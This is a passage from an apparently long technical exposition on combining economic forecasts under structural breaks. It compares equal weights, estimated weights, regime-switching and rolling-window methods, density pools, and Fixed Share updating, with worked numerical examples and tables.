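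The maximum gain also requires two forecasts with uncorrelated errors, and such pairs are rare. Elliott looked at forecasts of US output growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey that began in 1968. Of 1,229 pairs of forecasters, only one had negatively correlated errors, and few had a correlation below 0.4. At 0.4, the largest gain in his three-forecast example falls to just under 5%, so it would take more than ten years of quarterly data for that gain to exceed the error added by estimating the weights.

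He then formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters from the survey. For each group, he estimated the optimal weights on the first two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The simple average had the lower MSFE in 64% of the groups. He also tried a compromise that averages every possible subset of at least two forecasters and uses the average with the best record.

| Method | Most accurate of the three | Least accurate of the three |
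|---|---|---|
| Estimated optimal weights | 28% of groups | 59% |
| Average of all forecasters | 45% | 29% |
| Average of the best subset | 27% | 12% |

The same forecasters appear in many groups, so this is much less evidence than 9,015 independent tests would be. Still, someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome would choose the best-subset average, even though it was the most accurate method less often than any other.

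### A good record may only mean that the break has not come

A longer record reduces noise, but it helps less with the risk that a model has performed well only because the variable it omits has not yet changed.

The previous section's example with uncorrelated investment and exports shows this without any noise. If investment shifts first, by two standard deviations, the MSFE is 1.16 for the investment model and 5.16 for the export model, and the average product of their errors is 0.16. The optimal weight on the investment model is then (5.16 − 0.16)/(1.16 + 5.16 − 0.32), or five-sixths. Suppose the forecaster keeps this weight, and in a second episode investment is back at its old mean and exports shift instead.

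| Episode | Investment model | Exports model | Equal weights | Five-sixths on investment model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment shifts | 1.16 | 5.16 | 1.66 | 0.99 |
| Exports shift | 5.16 | 1.16 | 1.66 | 3.66 |
| Average | 3.16 | 3.16 | 1.66 | 2.33 |

Five-sixths was the best possible weight in the first episode, but in the second it more than doubled the MSFE compared with equal weights. A forecaster whose record included both episodes would have arrived at equal weights, because the models would have had the same average MSFE.

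Whether to trust the record therefore depends on which variable is likely to shift next. With these numbers, a weight of five-sixths beats equal weights if there is more than a 75% chance that the next shift will be in investment. A forecaster who has seen investment shift ten times and exports never might reasonably believe this, but one shift is very little evidence for it.

### Dropping a forecast that adds nothing

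One forecast encompasses another when the second adds no useful information to the first, so the second's optimal weight is zero. Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann explain that a new forecast should get weight only if it explains some of the errors of the forecasts already in the pool. In a stable economy, being encompassed is a good reason to drop a forecast.

The 40-year average and the no-change rule from the earlier example fit this definition exactly. While mean growth stays at 2%, their MSFEs are 1 and 2, and C is 1 because both errors include next year's random deviation from the mean. The optimal weight on the no-change rule is (1 − 1)/(1 + 2 − 2), which is zero. A test for encompassing will therefore tend to support dropping the rule, however long mean growth stays at 2%.

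Then mean growth rises to 5%. A year later, the no-change rule is much better than the other forecast, and its optimal weight has risen from zero to about 90%.

A weight estimated from the whole record adjusts slowly after a break. Suppose the record contains 40 quiet years and the forecaster re-estimates the weight every year. Ignoring sampling noise, the weight on the no-change rule is still zero after the first year at 5%, because both rules missed the shift equally. It rises to about 17% after the second year and passes one half only after the eighth. For most of that decade, an equal weight, which requires no data, would have been closer to the best one.

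Keeping the rule in the pool makes forecasts less accurate before a shift, but a small weight does little harm because the increase in MSFE depends on the square of the weight. A weight of 20% raises the MSFE from 1 to 1.04 while the mean is stable, and lowers it from 9.6 to 6.5 a year after the shift.

A no-change rule is easy to revive, so dropping it does little harm as long as somebody remembers it. Dropping a large model is harder to reverse because the model needs people who maintain its data and understand its equations. Keeping an encompassed forecast is probably most worthwhile when it comes from a large model and the model describes something that could become important.

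A weaker model can also be worth keeping when there is no break. Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, combined a model's forecasts with those of a smaller version that leaves out some variables. They found that this works well even when the larger model is the true one, probably because a forecaster has to estimate the larger model's extra coefficients from limited data, and mixing in the smaller model reduces the effect of errors in those estimates.

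### Two regimes that take turns

If regimes recur, a long record will contain all of them, and the question becomes how often each one occurs. Aiolfi and colleagues' model gives an exact answer. In the model, growth follows one driver in some periods and another in the rest. The drivers here are again investment and exports, and p is the share of time in which growth follows investment. Two forecasters each use a different driver and estimate its effect over a long history.

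Growth moves one for one with investment in a share p of the periods and does not respond to it in the others, so the estimated effect of investment is p. By the same reasoning, the estimated effect of exports is 1 − p. Neither estimate is right in any period, since the true effect of each variable is always 1 or 0.

Proposition 1 of Aiolfi and colleagues states when the equal-weight average beats both forecasts. If the drivers are uncorrelated and the forecasters observe them without noise, the condition is

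⅓ × (p/(1 − p))² < variance of exports / variance of investment < 3 × (p/(1 − p))².

To see where this comes from, set both variances to 1 and leave out the variance of the surprise, which is the same for every forecast. When growth follows investment, the investment model's error is 1 − p times investment, so its mean square is (1 − p)². When growth follows exports, the model misses all of exports and wrongly responds to investment, and the mean square is 1 + p². Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives 1 − p². Similar steps give the other two results:

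- investment model: 1 − p²
- exports model: 1 − (1 − p)²
- equal-weight average: 1 − ¾[p² + (1 − p)²].

The average beats the investment model if ¾[p² + (1 − p)²] > p². This simplifies to p/(1 − p) < √3, so p must be below √3/(1 + √3), or about 0.63. By symmetry, the average beats the exports model if p is above about 0.37. So the average beats both models only if the economy is in the investment regime between 37% and 63% of the time.

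Aiolfi and colleagues write, in describing one chart, that the average of two equally good forecasts always beats both. This can't be right at the extremes. If growth always follows investment, the investment model makes no avoidable error, and averaging its forecast with a different one makes the forecast worse.

The average beats both models only over a fairly narrow range of regime frequencies. If growth follows investment 70% of the time, the investment model has an MSFE of 0.51 and the average 0.57, although the exports model is much worse at 0.91. At 95%, the investment model has an MSFE of about 0.10 and the average 0.32. When the drivers are equally variable, using equal weights to insure against a regime that occurs one year in twenty therefore results in a much higher MSFE.

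### How much of the puzzle breaks explain

Breaks explain only part of the average's success in practice, according to the test by Aiolfi and colleagues in the previous section. The table shows how large that part is by comparing the average of 37 small models' forecasts with the forecast from whichever model had the best record up to that date. It makes this comparison first on US data and then on simulated data in which four common factors drive all the series. The simulations with breaks switch between two regimes.

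| Data | MSFE of the average, relative to the previously best model |
|---|---|
| Actual US data | 0.844 |
| Simulated, no breaks | 0.970 |
| Simulated, breaks in factor loadings (how each series responds to the factors) | 0.935 |
| Simulated, breaks in how the factors evolve | 0.953 |
| Simulated, breaks in the variances of the factors' shocks | 0.972 |

Averaging reduced the MSFE by about 16% on real data, but by only 3% in simulations without breaks. Adding breaks in factor loadings raised the simulated reduction to about 6.5%, which closes a little more than a quarter of the gap. Changes in the variances close none of it, which fits the theory, since they do not change how the series respond to the factors.

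The simulated regimes lasted only five quarters on average, because the process had a 20% chance of switching each quarter. The simulation therefore tests frequent switching between two familiar states. It is much weaker evidence about a single lasting shift, and the actual data may have contained breaks that no two-regime simulation can reproduce.

The gain from averaging also varied between series. It was 22% for asset returns, interest rates and spreads, but only 1% for measures of economic activity, which is less than in the simulation without breaks. This is discouraging for anyone forecasting growth, and it suggests that much of the overall 16% gain came from financial series and prices.

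Weighting the models by past accuracy hardly changed the result. Weights inversely proportional to each model's past MSFE, ignoring correlations, gave a relative MSFE of 0.853, and weights based on past ranking gave 0.837, compared with 0.844 for the simple average. The differences are probably small because none of the 37 models had a much better or worse record than the rest.

Aiolfi and colleagues also ran their survey comparison from the previous section with four statistical models instead of two. Equal weights beat more elaborate weights estimated by regression in 38 of the 56 cases, although the estimated weights won at all four horizons for unemployment. The regression also had to choose among 65,536 combinations of variables and forecasts each time, so it may have done poorly mainly because it searched so many options with so little data, rather than because it estimated weights.

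### Weights that follow the regime

If each model suits one regime, a forecaster can change the weights when the regime changes. How much this helps depends on how well the forecaster can predict the next regime.

In the two-regime model, with both regimes equally common and both drivers equally variable, a forecaster who picks the right model for the next period has an MSFE of 0.25, and one who picks the wrong model has 1.25. Averaging the two models gives an MSFE of 0.625 in both regimes. Switching therefore beats averaging if the forecaster picks correctly more than 62.5% of the time.

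That is harder than it sounds, because the forecaster must first identify the current regime and then hope that it lasts. If regimes have an 80% chance of continuing, as in the simulations above, a forecaster who always knows the current regime will be right about the next one 80% of the time and have an MSFE of 0.45. One who identifies the current regime correctly only 70% of the time will be right about the next one 62% of the time, not quite often enough to beat the average.

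A forecaster can also adjust the weights gradually as the probability of each regime changes. *Optimal Forecast Combination Under Regime Switching* (Elliott and Timmermann, 2005) does this with a Markov chain, in which the chance of each regime next period depends only on the current regime. Forecasters can't observe the regime directly, so they infer its probability from the data. Suppose a forecast should get a weight of 20% in one regime and 80% in another, and the second regime has a probability of 30%. The forecast then gets a weight of 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38%.

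Elliott and Timmermann combined survey forecasts with time-series forecasts and report that their method performed well for various macroeconomic variables. According to Aiolfi and colleagues, the best weights changed significantly over time, and neither the surveys nor the time-series models made the other redundant in every period. This is direct evidence against dropping a forecast because it currently adds nothing.

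Aiolfi and colleagues, however, describe the gains from time-varying weights as generally elusive. *The economic and statistical value of forecast combinations under regime switching*, a study of US asset returns, found clear gains from combining forecasts when returns switch between regimes, but the best combinations involved little or no estimation of the weights. Estimating separate weights for each regime reduces the problem of outdated weights but makes the estimates noisier, because each set is based on fewer observations.

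Lee and Seregina (2023), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, tried to reduce both problems at once. Professional forecasters tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, so the method first separates their shared errors from their individual ones. It then estimates weights for each regime, also using data from before the break but discounting them according to how useful they are. A penalty keeps the estimates for neighbouring regimes similar unless the data show a clear difference. In forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey, the combined forecast was more accurate than the simple average.

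Lee and Seregina make clear that the method covers only breaks that have already happened. This limit applies generally to weights that change with the regime. A Markov chain can learn from several recessions to give surveys more weight in a recession, but it has no data for learning the right weights in a regime that has never occurred.

### Weights based on recent errors

A forecaster who does not want to model the regimes can estimate the weights from recent errors in a rolling window, such as the last 20 periods. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) offers the clearest evidence that this can beat equal weights when there are breaks.

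They simulated series of 150 periods in which the outcome depends on its last four values for 50 periods, then on its last two for another 50, and finally only on the latest one. Six autoregressions, using between one and six past values, supplied the forecasts. The researchers compared the simple average with three ways of setting the weights:

- Regression weights, which come from regressing outcomes on the forecasts and aim for the best possible combination.
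- Bates–Granger weights without correlations, which are inversely proportional to past MSFEs.
- AFTER, an algorithm that starts with equal weights and multiplies each weight after every outcome by a score that falls steeply with the size of the latest error.

The table gives the mean squared errors over the last 100 periods, relative to the simple average.

| Data used for the weights | Regression | Bates–Granger without correlations | AFTER |
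|---|---|---|---|
| All past periods | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Last 40 periods | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Last 20 periods | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

When the weights are estimated from the whole record, all three methods forecast less accurately than the average. When they are estimated from the last 20 periods, AFTER beats the average by about 5% and the Bates–Granger weights beat it by 2%. The regression does worse with the shorter sample, because estimating six weights from 20 observations adds more error than the newer data remove. So recent data help only if the method can estimate its weights reliably from a small sample.

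However, the simulated series do not closely resemble economic growth. Qian and colleagues drew the coefficients at random between 0 and 1. A series grows explosively if its positive coefficients add up to more than 1, and four coefficients drawn this way do so 23 times out of 24. The experiment shows that equal weights are not always the safest choice after a break, but the size of the gain may be different in data that do not grow explosively.

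AFTER does much worse in other simulations. Zhao (2015), in *The Robustness of Forecast Combination in Unstable Environments*, generated forecast errors directly, which allowed exact control over when each forecaster became better or worse. In one experiment with 30 forecasters, all of their biases changed halfway through. The MSFE of a version of AFTER immediately rose by more than 30% relative to that of the simple average, while the relative MSFE of the Bates–Granger weights rose by 4%. In another experiment, the forecasters' accuracy changed three times. AFTER ended with about two and a half times the MSFE of the average, while the Bates–Granger weights did 2% better than the average.

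The two studies limited the data differently, which may explain much of this disagreement. Qian and colleagues calculated all the weights using only data from the window. In Zhao's simulations, the window limited only the estimate of each forecaster's usual error. AFTER still multiplied each new score by the previous weight, so old successes and failures continued to affect the weights. Zhao recommends periodically resetting the weights to be equal, and using the simple average if breaks are frequent or data are scarce.

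Across both studies, the Bates–Granger weights that ignore correlations perform most consistently under breaks. They stay close to equal unless the forecasters differ greatly in accuracy, so they rarely gain more than a few per cent and rarely lose much.

### Restricting the weights

Qian and colleagues argue that the puzzle arises partly because researchers compare methods that have different aims. Some methods try to match the best single forecast, which makes sense when that forecast is about as good as any combination. Others try to find the best combination, which can beat every single forecast when the forecasts contain different information. Finding the best combination is much harder. For K forecasts and a long record of T periods, the unavoidable increase in MSFE scales with K × log(1 + T/K)/T, compared with log(K)/T for matching the best single forecast. With 10 forecasts and 200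 periods, the first expression is about 13 times the second.

Because the forecaster rarely knows which task applies, Qian and colleagues propose treating the simple average as one more candidate. Their method calculates the simple average, the regression pool and the AFTER pool, then uses AFTER again to weight the three. On data from the Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1968 to 1990, the regression pool's MSFE was between 64% and 117% higher than the simple average's. The combined method ranged from 10% better than the simple average to 3% worse.

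A simpler compromise is to shrink estimated weights towards equality. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* explains that equal weights remove the errors from noisy estimation but ignore any evidence in the data about accuracy. In the investment and exports example, the weight estimated from the record was five-sixths on the investment model. Moving it halfway back to equality gives two-thirds and lowers the average MSFE over the two episodes from 2.33 to 1.83. Equal weights would have lowered it further, to 1.66, but they would have sacrificed more accuracy than the two-thirds weight if the next shift had been in investment again.

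Recent work on such restrictions includes Feng and colleagues' 2026 study of stock returns. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) compares the constraints that researchers place on weights. One of the most common is that the weights must sum to one.

Requiring the weights to sum to one can increase forecast error in a stable economy. In the two-regime model with equally common regimes, each forecaster uses only half of a driver's effect, so adding the two forecasts gives an MSFE of 0.5, compared with 0.625 for averaging them. But the sum works only because the model measures everything as a deviation from a known mean. Suppose that mean growth rises from 2% to 5% and both forecasts correctly adapt to 5%. A pool that adds up deviations from the old mean will forecast 2 + 3 + 3, or 8%. Weights that sum to one give 5%, so the constraint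 provides some protection against a location shift.

The accuracy of an equal-weighted average also depends on the choice of which forecasts to include. Qian and colleagues found that the simple average became less accurate when they added a copy of a forecast already in the pool, while AFTER hardly changed. Aiolfi and colleagues point out that the average is no longer hard to beat if poor forecasts dominate the pool. Part of its good reputation may come from studies of pools from which the bad forecasts had already been removed.

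Grouping similar forecasts before weighting them reduces this problem. Three trend forecasts of 2% growth and one mechanistic forecast of 5% average 2.75%, but weighting the two kinds equally gives 3.5%. Zhao grouped forecasts differently for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, sorting them into five groups by past accuracy and then weighting the group averages. Weighting the individual forecasters instead raised the MSFE by 9% on average. For protection against breaks, grouping by method makes more sense than grouping by accuracy, since forecasters who use the same method are likely to fail together.

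## Probability forecasts and the price of a small weight

A small weight changes a point forecast very little. If a trend forecast of 2% gets a weight of 90% and a mechanistic forecast of 6% gets 10%, the pool's forecast is 2.4%. If growth turns out to be 6%, the pool's squared error is about 13, compared with 16 for the trend forecast alone. Readers who see only the 2.4% also can't tell that one of the forecasts was 6%. Averaging probabilities instead of single numbers keeps that information, and even a small weight then limits how badly the pool can do.

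### Averaging distributions

A probability forecast gives a whole distribution of possible outcomes. Its density at a particular outcome measures how likely growth is to fall close to it. Suppose that the trend model's distribution for annual growth is normal, with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A fast-growth model has the same standard deviation but a mean of 6%. A linear pool is the weighted average of the two densities:

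pool density = w × fast density + (1 − w) × trend density.

Hall and Mitchell (2004) point out in *Density Forecast Combination* that a pool of normal distributions need not be normal and can have heavier tails. The trend model puts the probability of growth above 8% at 0.13%, and the fast model puts it at 16%. With a 10% weight on the fast model, the pool puts it at 1.7%. A finance ministry that prepares for anything with at least a 1% chance would plan for such growth if it used the pool but not if it used the trend model.

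In Hall and Mitchell's formula, the pool's variance is the average variance of the forecasts plus their disagreement about the mean. Here that is 4 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 4², or 5.44. The disagreement term, 1.44, also appears in the earlier identity for the squared error of a point pool, where it is subtracted.

Forecasters sometimes combine densities with a weighted geometric average instead, called a logarithmic pool. With these two models and the same weights, the result is a normal distribution centered on 2.4% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. It gives growth above 8% a probability of only 0.26%, which removes most of the probability the fast model assigned to that outcome.

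### What a weight guarantees

The log score of a probability forecast is the natural logarithm of the density it gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. Geweke and Amisano, in *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, give two reasons for using it. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and the score depends only on the density at the actual outcome. No other type of score has both properties.

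The guarantee for a linear pool takes two steps to derive. The pool's density is a sum of two terms, neither of them negative, so it is at least as large as either term alone:

pool density ≥ w × fast density.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log score of the pool ≥ log score of the fast model + ln w.

The pool's log score is therefore worse than the fast model's by at most −ln w and, by the same reasoning, worse than the trend model's by at most −ln(1 − w). With a 10% weight on the fast model, the shortfall is at most 0.105 if the trend model is right and at most 2.303 if the fast model is right. A shortfall of 2.303 means the pool gave the outcome a tenth of the density the fast model gave it.

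The two limits move in opposite directions as the fast model's weight, w, changes. With a weight of 1%, the pool can fall at most 0.010 behind the trend model if the trend model is right, but it can fall 4.6 behind the fast model. Equal weights limit both shortfalls to 0.69. If the fast model gets no weight, the pool's shortfall against it has no limit. If a forecaster believes the fast model has a probability q of being right, the probability-weighted average of the two limits is −q ln w − (1 − q) ln(1 − w), which is smallest when w equals q. So a forecaster who thinks the fast model has a 10% chance of being right should give it a weight of 10% rather than zero, even though the trend model is more likely to be right.

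The −ln w guarantee holds for a single history, even if the economy breaks only once, whereas Hendry and Clements's case for averaging point forecasts relies on repeated episodes. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, prove the guarantee for any sequence of data, without assuming anything about the process that generated it.

They also note that the same mathematics applies to investment. An investor with £100 puts £10 into a fund that bets according to the fast model and £90 into one that bets according to the trend model. Whatever happens, the investor ends up with at least a tenth of what the whole £100 would have become in the first fund, and at least nine-tenths of what it would have become in the second.

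But the guarantee is only relative to the models in the pool. If mean growth jumps to 15%, the fast model is wrong by 4.5 standard deviations and scores about 10 points below its best possible score. The pool stays within 2.3 points of that very poor score. The guarantee also applies to log scores, so it is most useful to people who would suffer from treating the outcome as nearly impossible. Someone who uses only the pool's mean gets the 2.4% forecast and very little protection.

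### Updating the weights every year

Forecasters usually issue a new forecast each year, so the guarantee depends on how they set the weights each time. If they reset the model's weight to 10% every year, they can lose up to 2.3 points every year. To limit the total loss, they must update the weights by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each weight by the density its model gave to the latest outcome and then rescales the weights to sum to one. In the same way, if the investor makes no transfers between the funds, the more successful fund becomes a larger share of the fortune.

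For the 2% and 6% models the update is very simple. Define the log odds of the fast model as the logarithm of its weight divided by the trend model's weight. A year with growth of g per cent changes the log odds by

[(g − 2)² − (g − 6)²]/8 = g − 4.

A year of 6% growth adds 2 to the log odds, a year of 2% growth subtracts 2, and a year of 4% growth leaves them unchanged. A weight of 10% corresponds to log odds of about −2.2. One year of 6% growth raises them to −0.2, a weight of 45%, and a second raises them to 1.8, a weight of 86%.

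The table shows how far each forecast's total log score falls below the better model's if growth is exactly 6% every year or exactly 2% every year.

| Years | 6% growth: trend model alone | 6% growth: weight fixed at 10% | 6% growth: weight updated from 10% | 2% growth: weight fixed at 10% | 2% growth: weight updated from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.01 | 2.15 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
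| 5 | 10.0 | 7.53 | 2.30 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 40.0 | 30.12 | 2.30 | 1.81 | 0.11 |

With updated weights, nearly all of the pool's loss comes in the first two years, and the pool then follows the fast model closely. The trend model's loss keeps growing by 2 points a year. When growth stays at 2%, the updated pool's loss also comes early, and its total never exceeds 0.105.

Growth is unlikely to be exactly 6% two years in a row. If it varies around 6% with a standard deviation of 2 points, independently from year to year, the fast model has more than half the weight after two years in about 74% of cases. If growth varies around 2% instead, the fast model wrongly gains more than half the weight by then in about 1.4% of cases.

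A forecaster who can't revise the forecast gets the same protection by pooling forecasts of the whole path. Each model gives a joint density for growth in all of the next 20 years, and the pool averages the two densities with weights of 10% and 90%. Its total log score exactly equals that of the yearly forecasts with updated weights, because the pooled forecast already specifies what to expect in year 10 if growth is fast in years 1 to 9. This matters for very long forecasts, where a robust device such as the no-change rule can't adapt.

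### Long calm periods

Updating works badly when the better model changes after many years. Starting from a weight of 10%, 20 calm years at 2% growth reduce the fast model's log odds by 40, to about −42.2, which is a weight of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. If growth then rises to 6%, the weight takes another 20 years to return to 10%. It reaches 45% in the 21st year and 86% in the 22nd. If growth had risen at the start, the weight would have reached 86% in two years.

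The guarantee still holds, but it has become almost useless, because it compares the pool with the best single model over the whole history, and after a structural break no single model is very good over that whole history. The two models have the same total log score over the 40 years, because each was right for 20, and the pool's score equals theirs. A forecaster who had used the trend model for the first 20 years and the fast model for the next 20 would have scored 40 points more. Koolen and de Rooij add that a pool with Bayesian weights can never beat the best model in it over the full record, however long.

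Geweke and Amisano found this behaviour in US data. They combined three kinds of model that central banks use: a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, a vector autoregression and a dynamic factor model, which summarises many series with a few common factors. Each gave quarterly probability forecasts of seven variables, including output, inflation and interest rates, from 1966 to 2010. From the early 1970s, Bayesian updating gave essentially all the weight to the factor model.

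| Average log score per quarter | 1966–2010 | 1966–84 | 1985–2007 | 2008–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General equilibrium model | −6.19 | −7.36 | −4.76 | −8.92 |
| Vector autoregression | −6.29 | −8.02 | −4.48 | −8.95 |
| Factor model | −6.11 | −7.12 | −4.81 | −9.06 |
| Equal-weight pool | −5.80 | −6.85 | −4.49 | −8.66 |

The factor model had the best score up to 1984 and the worst in both later periods, but the Bayesian weights never moved away from it. A pool with fixed equal weights did better than each of the three models over the full period, beating the factor model by about 0.3 points a quarter, or 54 points over 179 quarters. The vector autoregression did slightly better than the equal-weight pool between 1985 and 2007, but nobody could have known in 1985 that it would.

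Bayesian weights end up on one model because each weight is the probability that a given model is the correct one, assuming that the pool contains a correct model. An alternative is to choose the weights that would have given the pool the best log score so far. *Optimal Prediction Pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2009) gives the condition for a second model to get some weight, which is surprisingly easy to meet. The ratio of the second model's density to the first's, averaged over past outcomes, must be above 1.

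In the growth example, the ratio for a year at 10% is about 403, so one such year would give the fast model some weight even in a 400-year record. Under Bayesian updating, three years at 2% would cancel out that year. In a simulated case, Geweke and Amisano paired a good model with a much worse one that allowed for outcomes to which the good model gave almost no probability. After 100 observations, the worse model's Bayesian weight was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, but its weight in the best pool was 9%. That pool's expected log score was about 39 points higher than the good model's.

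Such weights are still estimates from the past, so, like the estimated weights for point forecasts, they offer little protection against a first break.

### Moving a little weight back each year

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved the problem of long calm periods with an algorithm called Fixed Share. After each Bayesian update, it moves a small fixed share of every model's weight to the other models. With two models and a share of 2%,

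new weight = 0.98 × updated weight + 0.02 × the other model's updated weight.

During the calm years the fast model's weight now settles at about 2.3% instead of shrinking towards zero, because each year the model receives 2% of the trend model's weight. When growth rises to 6%, the fast model's weight increases to 16% after one year, 59% after two and 90% after three. The fast model therefore regains more than half the weight in two years rather than 22.

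The cost of this insurance follows from the same reasoning as before. Start from equal weights and consider 50 annual forecasts. If the trend model is best throughout, the pool's total density is at least half of the trend model's, multiplied by 0.98 for each of the 49 transfers. The shortfall is therefore at most

ln 2 − 49 × ln 0.98 = 1.7.

If the best model changes once, one factor of 0.98 becomes 0.02, the share that moved to the new best model. The shortfall relative to someone who switched models at exactly the right moment is at most

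ln 2 − 48 × ln 0.98 − ln 0.02 = 5.6.

These limits are close to the actual losses in the example. If growth is exactly 2% for 50 years, the Fixed Share pool loses 1.67, about one point more than the 0.69 that plain Bayesian updating from equal weights would lose. If growth is 2% for 25 years and then 6% for 25 years, the pool loses 5.3 relative to perfect switching, almost 45 points less than the 50 that Bayesian updating would lose.

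*Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (Koolen and van Erven, 2010) describes a slightly different version. With a small probability each year, the forecaster forgets the record and returns to the starting weights. If those weights are 90% and 10%, only a tenth of the share goes to the fast model. After 20 calm years and three years of 6% growth, its weight is still just under half. A forecaster who initially considers fast growth unlikely will be slower to recognise it later, unless the share goes entirely to the other model.

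The main difficulty is choosing the share. The next table gives the limits for 50 forecasts starting from equal weights, and how long the fast model takes to regain more than half the weight after 20 calm years.

| Share moved each year | Largest loss if nothing changes | Largest loss if the best model changes once | Years at 6% to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.9 | 6.2 | 3 |
| 2% | 1.7 | 5.6 | 2 |
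| 5% | 3.2 | 6.2 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 8.1 | 2 |

A share of 2% is almost ideal for one change in 50 years, but a forecaster would have to know in advance that there would be one. The table suggests that setting the share too low does little harm. A share of 0.5% raises the limit for one change by only about 0.7 and delays recovery by a year. A share of 10% makes the limit high in every case.

Koolen and de Rooij list two drawbacks of Fixed Share. The forecaster must choose the share beforehand, and the loss it adds keeps growing even if no further changes occur. They discuss methods that learn the share from the data, which over 50 years add at most about 2.6 to the loss compared with the best possible share. They also discuss reducing the share over time, roughly in proportion to one divided by the number of periods. But a shrinking share gives less protection the longer growth goes without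 a break. It therefore seems a poor choice for someone worried about a first break after a century of steady growth, unless there is reason to think breaks are becoming rarer.

A minimum weight is even simpler. The forecaster updates by Bayes' rule and raises any weight below 2% to 2%, taking the difference from the other model. With two models, the limits of 1.7 and 5.6 also apply to this rule, because their derivation requires only that each model keeps at least 98% of its own weight and ends up with at least 2% of the other's weight.

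Including more models broadens the protection but increases the possible loss. With N equally weighted models and no sharing, the loss is at most ln N, as Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) note, or 4.6 points for 100 models. Under Fixed Share, each change of model adds a further loss that also rises with the logarithm of the number of models. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply a version of Fixed Share to British inflation in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*. To limit this loss, they test whether a forecast has ever been useful before they add it. Such a test would exclude any model that a forecaster keeps only in case of a first break.

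A large test on hard-drive failures agrees closely with the theory. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) combines 20 to 30 probability forecasts of how many drives of each type will fail. Bayesian weights without sharing finished about 3 points behind the best single forecast, almost exactly ln N. Fixed Share beat the best single forecast by about 400 points on quarterly data and more than 500 on yearly data, for every share above a small minimum. Always using the forecast with the best record so far lost 58 points on quarterly data and 408 on yearly data. But drives of many types fail in every period, so the weights had far more data to learn from than annual growth figures provide.

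### Reasons why learning would be slower

In the example, each year's growth is independent of the last. Actual booms and slumps often last several years, so a second good year is weaker evidence than the first. If deviations from the mean have a correlation of 0.5 from one year to the next, a second consecutive year at 6% adds only 0.67 to the log odds instead of 2. Two years at 6% then raise the fast model's weight from 10% to 62%. A forecaster who ignores the correlation would still calculate 86% and too often mistake an ordinary boom for a new regime.

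Errors in the data weaken the evidence further. Suppose the first estimate of growth has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. A year at 6% then adds 1.6 to the log odds, and two years bring the weight to 73%. The forecaster can wait for better figures, but the weights then react later. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice with forecasts of electricity demand in seven European zones. It combines the published forecast with two corrections estimated from that forecast's past errors. When the corrections used provisional figures, the combination beat the published forecast in four zones, judged by the final figures. When they used the final figures, even with a delay of 30 days, it did so in all seven. Waiting was clearly worthwhile there, but revisions to growth figures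 can take years, and a forecaster who waits for them loses much of the fast recovery.

Gradual change causes a longer delay. Suppose that growth rises by 0.2 points a year, from 2% to 6% over 20 years. Each year below 4% counts as evidence for the trend model, although growth is already rising. The fast model's Bayesian weight starts at 10%, falls to about 1 in 70,000 after 10 years, and passes one half only in the year after growth reaches 6%. Under Fixed Share with a 2% share, the weight passes one half after 15 years, when growth is 5%. Koolen and de Rooij suggest a better design for gradual change, with many models ordered by their means, for example 2%, 2.5%, 3% and so on. The weight then moves mainly between neighbouring models, and the extra loss depends on how far the mean has drifted in total.

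The two models in the example also never change, while real forecasters re-estimate theirs as data come in. Koolen and van Erven show that learning from another regime's data can make a model much worse. In their simulations, models that learned only from the current segment of the data did far better than the same models trained on everything. Koolen and van Erven therefore reset the models as well as the weights whenever the algorithm allows for a switch. But if the regimes are similar, a model that discards the old data has less to learn from.

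## Other ways to protect a forecast from a break

A forecaster with only one model can also guard against breaks by correcting the model's forecasts after they go wrong or by changing the data used to estimate it. If these methods work as well as pooling, there is less reason to keep a second model.

### Correcting a forecast with its own past errors

Bias correction means adding the average past error to each new forecast. If a model's forecasts have been one point too low on average, the forecaster raises the next one by a point. Differencing means forecasting only the change from the variable's latest value, so a past mistake about the level no longer affects the next forecast.

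Hendry and Clements tried both on the British gas, electricity and water data. For the linear trend, differencing means adding the average past yearly rise to the latest output. For the exponential trend, it means raising the latest output by the average past growth rate.

Output reached 125 in 1962, but the fitted linear trend gave a forecast of only 124.2 for 1963. Bias correction added the average error to date, 0.8, and raised the forecast to 125.0. Differencing added the average yearly rise, 4.8, to the 1962 output and gave 129.8, the closest of the three to the actual output of 133.

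The table gives the sums of squared errors for 1950 to 1965. The last row uses the weights that would have been best in hindsight, limited to values between zero and one. Its final entry is calculated from the published output figures.

| Forecast | Uncorrected | Bias-corrected | Differenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear trend | 263.3 | 211.9 | 73.9 |
| Exponential trend | 84.4 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| Best weighted average of the two | 78.8 | 77.0 (all weight on the exponential trend) | about 56 |

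With bias correction, the exponential trend alone is slightly more accurate than the original pool (an error of 77.0 against 78.8). With differencing, its error falls to 59.0, which no weighted average of the uncorrected forecasts can match. The pool had an advantage in this comparison, because its weight of 0.16 was chosen with hindsight, while the corrections used only errors and output figures known at the time.

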